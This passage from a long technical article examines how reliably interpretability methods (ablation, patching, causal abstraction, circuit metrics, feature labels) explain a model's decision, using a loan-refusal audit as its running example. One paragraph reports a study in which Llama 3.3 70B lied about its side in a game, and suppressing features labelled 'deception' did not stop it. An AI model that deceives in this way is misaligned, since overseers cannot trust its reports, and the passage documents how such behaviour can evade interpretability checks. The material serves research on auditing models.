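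The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups and carries out three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John". The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that work without them.

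Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without it. When they removed attention layer 18 on a factual question, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally push against the most likely answer, also did so less. The team used replacement activations from 15 other prompts, and results varied widely between them, so a single replacement would have been unreliable.

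Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text. They compare the total change in the right answer's raw score with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this effect, called self-repair, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Removing a head that had been helping sometimes improved the model's performance.

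Part of the explanation, possibly 30%, is simple arithmetic. Before it calculates the scores, the model divides the last activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, then for a head that affects nothing else

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

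Suppose the score is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no backup part compensated for its removal.

If a refusal survives the removal of the "missed payment" feature, the feature may still have produced the original refusal, because a backup part may have taken over when it was removed. To check, an auditor can freeze all later parts at the values they had in the original run and remove the feature again. This measures what the feature contributed directly, but leaves out anything it contributed through those later parts. The auditor should also delete the sentence about the missed payment from the application itself. A backup part that relies on the same sentence would then lose its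 input, so the refusal could disappear even though no single internal part was necessary for it.

### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Activations from real inputs occupy only some of the mathematically possible positions, and mixing two of them can produce a combination that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r, including (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 times r from its centre. They found that three common kinds of intervention produced unnatural activations. These are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can mislead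 researchers if they activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network of three units in which this happens. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Researchers often patch only one direction v in an activation. To patch from input A into input B, they calculate

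h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose A is 5, B is 1, and v points equally along the first two units. The patched units hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for an input of 5. The direction v combines a unit that never affects the output with one that never varies without patching. It seems to store the input only because the patch used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

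Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the eighth layer's MLP to carry the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the lead of the right name by 47% on average, although patching the whole MLP didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the component of the direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the activation that passes between layers reduced the lead by 141%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and still by 127% after the same correction. Patching a direction can therefore find a real mechanism, but a change in the output doesn't guarantee that it has.

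Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same check to the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries the signal. With inputs of 1 and 5, the corrected patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rules out the unit. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts often share a signal, so one part that shifts the lead by half deserves attention even if it cannot change the answer alone.

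Wu, Geiger and colleagues are right that the check is unreliable. But someone explaining a past decision needs to know what was active at the time, and a unit at zero contributed nothing to the original output. (Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can redescribe their small network so that the units swap roles. In a real model, this would mean mixing activations from separate components.)

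In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) provide some evidence on whether this often misleads researchers in practice. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions relied on them. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from natural ones did not identify these interventions. On a task about pronouns, the two simplest distance measures did worse than guessing.

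Their own test instead keeps each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when a hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, but poorly on the larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual. Adding a check on combinations helped in some models but not others.

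In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one demanding test, which trained a direction while excluding the directions most likely to be genuine. The risk of finding a wrong mechanism is therefore greater when a program searches for any direction that produces the desired answer than when it simply swaps a whole part between two real applications.

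Resample ablation, which replaces a part's values with values from other real inputs, reduces the risk of unnatural states. But if the replacement comes from someone who also missed a payment, it doesn't remove the information about the missed payment. An auditor could instead use a dozen applications that resemble the applicant's but contain no missed payment, and report the spread of results.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

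The tests described so far show that a part affects the decision, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a complete explanation, written as a small program. For the loan decision, the program might calculate the ratio of debt to income and refuse the loan if the ratio exceeds 0.4. Researchers match each variable in the program with a part of the model, swap that part's activation between two inputs, and check whether the model gives the answer the program predicts.

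A well-chosen swap can distinguish between rival explanations, such as whether a part holds the applicant's debt-to-income ratio or only the debt. The applicant owes $31,000 and earns $52,000, a ratio of about 0.60. Suppose a second person has the same debt but earns $100,000, a ratio of 0.31. Moving the part's value from the second person's run into the applicant's should produce an approval if the part holds the ratio, and should change nothing if it holds only the debt.

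The share of swaps on which the model and the program agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues report around 85% for a simple reasoning task in a language model called Alpaca, even in situations not used to find the match. A value of 100% would mean that the program agrees with the model on every swap tried, but not necessarily on every possible swap. The test also provides much weaker evidence if researchers allow an arbitrarily complicated match between variables and activations.

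In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing, which tests whether the things assumed irrelevant in an explanation really are. To test the claim that only the ratio affects the refusal, an auditor replaces the ratio part's activation with one from another application whose ratio is 0.60, whatever its name, income or wording. The auditor also replaces everything assumed irrelevant with values from random applications. If the probability of refusal stays near 80%, the explanation passes the test. If it drops to 55%, the explanation has left out something that mattered.

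The most thorough version gives each path through the model its own replacement inputs. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, and a signal can pass through or around each one. Even if we ignore separate heads and token positions, a 12-layer model has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths, and a 93-layer model such as Kimi K3 has about 10⁵⁶. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves this kind of test out of its experiments because the test is often intractable. An auditor can still test a coarser explanation by scrubbing a few large parts.

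### Scoring the GPT-2 circuit

Wang and colleagues score their circuit with three measures. Let F be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56, and the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. To find F(C) for the circuit C, they replace every attention head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences about three unrelated people. (They leave the MLPs in place, so the circuit doesn't explain what those do.)

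Faithfulness here asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

This is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the lead. A high score does not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, one of them alone scores perfectly.

Completeness addresses this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set K of parts within the circuit, the difference

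|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example of identical circuits, suppose we name only one and then remove it. The account now has nothing left, but the model still works, so the difference is large and exposes the omission.

The GPT-2 circuit behaved much like the full model when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both, whether they removed random sets or whole groups. But a search for more damaging combinations found one that made the circuit and the model behave very differently, with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The heads in such combinations usually had no obvious connection to one another.

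Minimality asks whether every part in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v important:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value on this test, although some contributed little more than that.

A single faithfulness score is not enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but removing groups of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The full circuit also contains two heads that make the right answer less likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that leaving out such heads can raise a circuit's score to 100% or more even when it contains only some of the parts that help.

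Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. The circuit depends on detecting repeated names, so mentioning Mary twice should lead the model to the wrong name. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made GPT-2 wrongly rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. Adding an extra mention of John instead caused errors 0.4% of the time. This result supports the account more than another percentage point of faithfulness would, although the team accepts that people could have found such sentences without the circuit.

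### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable tests of the same circuit. Replacing activations with those from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised it, to a median well above 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis.

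The percentage recovered also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has leads of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has leads of 3 and 1. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate each sentence's percentage first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Some of these choices test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head does, including its part in deciding that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average from similar sentences preserves that part and tests only how the model picks which name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that one can't define the best circuit for a set of inputs without also specifying the ablation. For a loan decision, the replacement should match the applicant's question. If the applicant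 asks why the model refused the loan instead of approving it, the replacement values should come from approved applications, because zeros might destroy the model's ability to answer in one word.

Chance also affects the scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated that two scores for the same circuit can differ by a median of 5.6 percentage points when only the sample of 200 test prompts changes, so a claimed improvement of 3 points could easily be noise. Even a clear difference can be misleading, because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness. In such cases on two tasks, with zeros as replacements, the higher-scoring circuit did about 25 points worse on new examples.

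### A good average and one disputed case

An applicant cares about one decision, and an average score can hide a failure on that decision. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit's scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher consider most of the extreme scores harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, so it can become very large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.42, the score is 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.40. Across their tests, the worst scores usually came from inputs with small effects, while the absolute difference between the circuit's effect and the model's tended to be larger where the effects were larger.

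This defence of the circuits is fair, but it would not reassure an applicant whose case was close. If the model favours refusal by 0.1 and the circuit is wrong by 0.40, the circuit may predict approval. An auditor should report the plain difference alongside the model's margin in the disputed case, and check that the circuit alone gives the same decision.

A circuit may also no longer apply after a small change in wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found separate circuits for individual sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, although circuits within each group had much in common. Averaging over both groups could therefore produce a circuit that the model never uses. The researchers doubt that one complete circuit can be found for a task that can be phrased in countless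 ways. Using models trained to have few non-zero weights did not solve the problem.

Two applicants with the same finances may get the same refusal through different computations because one wrote in full sentences and the other sent a list. A bank that validated its circuit on lists would have to test it again on the application written in full sentences.

### What the remainder can hide

Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained part can contain something decisive, so it should not be treated as a margin of error.

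Suppose the debt and missed-payment parts supply 1.00 of refusal's lead of 1.39 over approval, or 72%. These parts alone would lead to a refusal. But the remaining 0.39 could be the sum of 1.50 from the applicant's postcode, pushing towards refusal, and −1.11 from a long employment history, pushing towards approval. Without the postcode's contribution, the lead would be −0.11 and the model would favour approval, so an account that covers 72% of the lead can still omit the input that decided the case.

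For a decision with serious consequences, the auditor should test whether the unnamed parts used any factor that would make the decision unlawful or dangerous, such as the applicant's postcode. The auditor should first rerun the whole application with a different postcode, since this takes less work than patching. The second test is to record the activations of all the unnamed parts in that run and patch them into the original run. If the lead hardly changes, the unnamed parts probably didn't use the postcode much, though backups and unnatural states can make this result misleading. Neither test helps with a factor that nobody thought to check, such as the name of the applicant's school.

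How much of the model an account can leave unexplained depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to show that a missed payment contributed to a refusal needs good evidence about only one part. Showing that ethnicity played no role requires accounting for every part that might carry information about it, so 95% coverage could be enough for the first claim but not for the second.

### Proofs based on mechanisms

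A mathematical proof can bound the effect of the parts of a model that an explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers whose task was to output the largest number in a short list of whole numbers. Each model had one attention layer with a single head and no MLP.

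Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the mechanism, in which the head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. That proof must also show that the rest of the model is too weak to change the answer, at least for a certain share of the lists.

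Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and proofs based on an understanding more faithful to the model guaranteed a higher accuracy. Proofs like these offer a way to measure an explanation without choosing an ablation, since a proof has to cover every input in its scope.

The main obstacle was again the remainder, here many small deviations from the ideal mechanism with no pattern that the researchers could describe briefly. A short proof therefore had to assume that they all pushed in the worst direction at once, although in practice they mostly cancelled out. These worst-case allowances add up within a single layer and would compound over many layers. A proof about a loan model would also need a mathematical definition of a correct refusal, which is much harder to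 write than a definition of the largest number in a list.

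## Whether a different account would fit as well

Two different accounts of why a model refused a loan can both pass every test an auditor runs. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if only one value of it could fit the evidence. By analogy, an explanation of a decision is identifiable if it is the only candidate that fits what researchers can observe by running the model and intervening on it.

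Suppose the bank's auditor traces the refusal to the debt-to-income ratio, the applicant's expert traces it to the postcode, and both accounts pass the tests. A court deciding whether to overturn the refusal can't rely on either. Rerunning the application with a different postcode might settle this dispute, but some rival accounts predict the same result for every rerun and differ only in how they describe what happens inside the model.

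*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal case, restated here as a loan model. Two internal parts, A and B, each record whether the applicant missed a payment, and the model refuses the loan if either part is active. The circuit could be A alone, B alone, or both. All three candidates give the same answers as the full model when an auditor removes everything outside the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are equally small and swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

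A different intervention can tell the accounts apart. If the auditor switches A on for an applicant who never missed a payment, the model rejects the application. The account that names only B predicts an approval, so it is wrong. Switching B on rules out the account that names only A, which leaves the account that names both. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing accounts.

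### Many explanations of one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a program to check every candidate explanation. They used both of the approaches that researchers take. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its steps.

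One network computed XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Starting from an algorithm instead, the search found 159 ways to match the algorithm's steps with parts of the network. Larger networks had even more explanations.

A simple example shows how one circuit can have two readings. Suppose one neuron computes OR (at least one input is 1), another computes AND (both are 1), and a third combines them:

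| Inputs | OR neuron | AND neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third neuron might compute "OR and not AND", or it might compute "OR differs from AND". These rules disagree only when the OR neuron is 0 and the AND neuron is 1, which no input can produce. An auditor could force that combination, but the result would describe a state the model never reaches by itself.

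Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that complete the sentences about Mary and John, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. They found two circuits that each got every sentence right but shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, or 4.1%. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task.

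But a circuit that works alone may not do the same job inside the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. The two circuits are therefore not simply backups for each other.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined single answers, which is closer to the applicant's situation. To reach the answer "Scar" to one question, the model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from a run that asked only for the main character, and the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and repeated the experiment on other two-step questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights.

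The full group made the model favour the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model was less sure. It happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 in raw score, but on only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. A lead of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98% when there are two possible answers. The refused applicant's lead was 1.39, so if loan decisions behave similarly, two experts could well name entirely different neurons and both reverse the refusal.

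### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for positive results that would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results, in which methods produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. These methods include the saliency maps discussed earlier, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares sparse autoencoders trained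 on random transformers with those trained on trained ones, across a wide range of model sizes. In many settings, the two groups got similar scores for accuracy and for how well automatic descriptions fitted their features.

An auditor can check for this by repeating the whole analysis on B untrained copies of the model. If k of them score at least as well as the real model, the probability of such a good score by chance is at most about

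p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 1%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that use the internal activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from untrained copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The words of a sentence already carry much of this information, and some of it survives passing through untrained layers. Similarly, a probe for "missed payment" in a loan model may only be detecting the words in the application.

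Passing this test shows only that training made a difference, not that the explanation is right. Yavuz describes a case where another control was needed. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

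*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation has to answer, which explanations they considered, and how they measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. They would report the uncertainty in this error and every explanation that fits about equally well, instead of choosing one.

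In the loan case, the auditor could test competing explanations by swapping internal states between applications 200 times. If "the model compares debt with income" correctly predicts 188 of the results and "the model uses only debt" correctly predicts 186, the auditor should report both explanations, then run more swaps for which they predict different results. The auditor could still leave an inconvenient explanation off the list of those tested, but the applicant's expert could see that it was missing.

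### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction, which tests whether a model follows the steps of a small program, needs a mapping between the program's variables and the model's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm that solves the same task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

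- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If every layer of a loan model still contains the whole application in some form, a complicated mapping can extract the debt and income, calculate their ratio, and convert the result into an activation that produces the required answer. The swaps would then give the predicted results even if the model itself never compares debt with income.

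Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice, including for models that break the fifth assumption. They used the task about two names and an algorithm that first records the order of the names. With a small neural network as the mapping, the algorithm matched untrained language models on 100% of swaps. In a model with 410 million weights, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

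Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not perform further calculations on them. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. The restriction has some independent support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings, and these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

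Testing on new material is another safeguard. The complicated mappings did badly when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to find the mapping. An auditor should therefore decide how complicated the mapping may be before looking for it, then test it on applications with new names and amounts.

### Changing the seed or the wording

Two auditors who run the same analysis with slightly different settings may not find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred when the starting weights changed. A second auditor might therefore find no match for the first one's "missed payment" feature.

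*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output, while the others have weak individual effects. The unstable features tend to lie in the same regions of activation space each time, although their individual directions differ. An auditor could train several autoencoders and rely only on features, or groups of features, that appear in most of them.

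Evidence on rewording is mixed. As described earlier, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found almost unrelated circuits for two groups of sentence patterns that tested the same grammar rule. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that rate text and found much more stable circuits. In one case, the circuit found after rewording the instruction shared 74.9% of its connections with the original, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits found on two halves of the same data. The results may differ because changing the instruction disturbs a model less than changing the structure of the sentence it processes.

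More stable accounts can also be less detailed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, were consistent across examples, but largely because the same components appeared in the circuits for every task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Some of the variation comes from how programs choose a circuit's parts. They estimate each connection's importance from a sample of inputs and keep the highest-scoring ones. With a cut-off of 0.50, a connection that scores 0.51 on one sample and 0.49 on another will appear in only the first circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests that a stable core of connections might remain even while the less important ones change.

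### Two analysts, one model

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John, varying seven choices, such as the ablation method and the measure of success. All the options came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves.

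The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many parts in early layers, and the next most common (28%) attributed it to a few parts in late layers. When everyone had to use the same measure of success, 59.4% of pairs still differed. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient threshold tested was 80%.

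These figures probably overstate how often careful auditors would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. An auditor should reject such circuits before filing anything. Early and late layers may also both be involved, as they are in the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Even so, when Mahale compared only the layers named in circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

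Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can be samples of the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy sequences of common or rare words. Even for words of similar frequency, two circuits from the same model shared on average only 38% to 80% of their connections, depending on the model. Yet circuits found on one group of words mostly worked on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

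Mahale rejects this explanation for GPT-2 because the circuits there got different sentences right, with agreement barely above chance. The quality of the circuits may explain part of the conflict. Every circuit in Makou and colleagues' study, except those in the smallest model, recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Even so, circuits found on common words in the largest model were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Before treating two circuits as rival explanations of a refusal, an auditor should check whether each reproduces the model's decisions on the applications used to find the other, including the disputed one.

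### When one account is enough

As Williams and colleagues argue, two accounts can both be true if they describe the model at different levels. The auditor then has to show that the two accounts predict the same result for every swap that both cover.

This reply does not work for accounts that make different predictions. Suppose that an internal state holds the debt-to-income ratio according to one account, but only the debt according to another. The two accounts predict different results for the swap described earlier, with someone who has the same debt but a higher income. They are competing claims about the same state, and calling them different levels would only hide the conflict.

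A more pragmatic reply is that an account only needs to predict what interventions will do. Méloux and colleagues consider this view and suggest that an account may then not need to be unique. The view works well for a bank that wants to repair its model. If switching off a feature stops wrongful refusals without affecting other decisions, it hardly matters that switching off a different feature would also have worked. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register such predictions before generating the test data, so that the predictions are really tested.

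The auditor can assign blame based on whatever all the surviving accounts share. If ten accounts fit the evidence and all ten include the debt, the auditor can reasonably say that the debt contributed to the refusal. If only two of them include the postcode, the bank still has not shown that the postcode played no part.

The hardest case is a model in which either the debt or the postcode is enough to cause a refusal. Changing the postcode alone doesn't change the decision, so an account that names only the debt predicts that result correctly. It fails when the auditor removes the debt's influence and the model still refuses. An account that names both causes fits both results. The remaining dispute is legal, since a court would have to decide whether to overturn a refusal that had an unlawful cause when a lawful one would have produced the same result.

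## Whether the words given to internal states are true

If a refusal disappears when an auditor removes an internal state, the auditor has evidence that the state affected the decision. The claim that the state means "missed payment", "risk" or "doubt" needs separate evidence. A feature labelled "missed payment" might respond to the word "missed", and be just as active when an application says the applicant missed a train. Removing the feature would have the same effect on this application whether or not the label was right, but if the label were wrong, a bank that repeated it would be giving the applicant a false reason.

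A label may also describe the text that activates a feature without describing what the feature does. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it lied about which side it was on. They strengthened and weakened features with automatically generated labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", but the model kept lying. The labels may have been inaccurate, or the features may have responded to text about deception without helping to produce the model's lies.

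### How features get their labels

Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from examples. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one standard procedure. A program runs 50,000 short fragments of web text through the model and records the feature's strength at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It takes the 20 fragments with the highest strengths and shows five of them to GPT-4, which proposes a label. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict the feature's strength at each token of ten other fragments, five with high strengths and five random ones. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

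Looking mainly at the strongest examples can reward labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds only to pets. They imagine testing it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
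| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of pictures that are both active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active, fit the label, or both. Someone who looked only at the active pictures could not tell whether "pet" or "animal" was the better label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring measures penalised labels that were too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, which is the standard procedure.

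The label given to a neuron can also depend on which texts are examined. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron for which the examples that activated it most strongly in one dataset suggested that it represented song titles. Its strongest examples among sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those in a third dataset suggested yet another meaning.

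*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without any reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as paraphrases of the reasoning that no longer activated the feature. No feature met the study's deliberately strict criteria for representing reasoning. Similarly, a feature labelled "doubt about repayment" might only detect the word "however".

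Features can also stay inactive when their labels suggest they should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor passages did not cause these failures. Human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. Most features were active on most of their new passages, but an auditor can't conclude from an inactive "ethnicity" feature that the model did not represent the applicant's ethnicity.

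Some labels may get high scores that have little to do with the label. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and some passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 such tests stored on Neuronpedia. Passages where the feature was active had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule had an advantage because it used the exact number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without this information still beat the language models on 500 further features, by 90.2% to 84.4%.

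A high score is weak evidence for a label if a rule can match that score without reading the label, though Chen does not conclude that the labels or published rankings of features are wrong. One control is to shuffle the labels among the features. On passages without the giveaways such a rule relies on, one model's predictions correlated with the real strengths at 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

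*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses more demanding examples to write and test feature labels. Its labels are based on weak as well as strong activations, and some test passages activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled. To test a "missed payment" label, an auditor could include passages about missed appointments and payments made on time.

### How natural language autoencoders work

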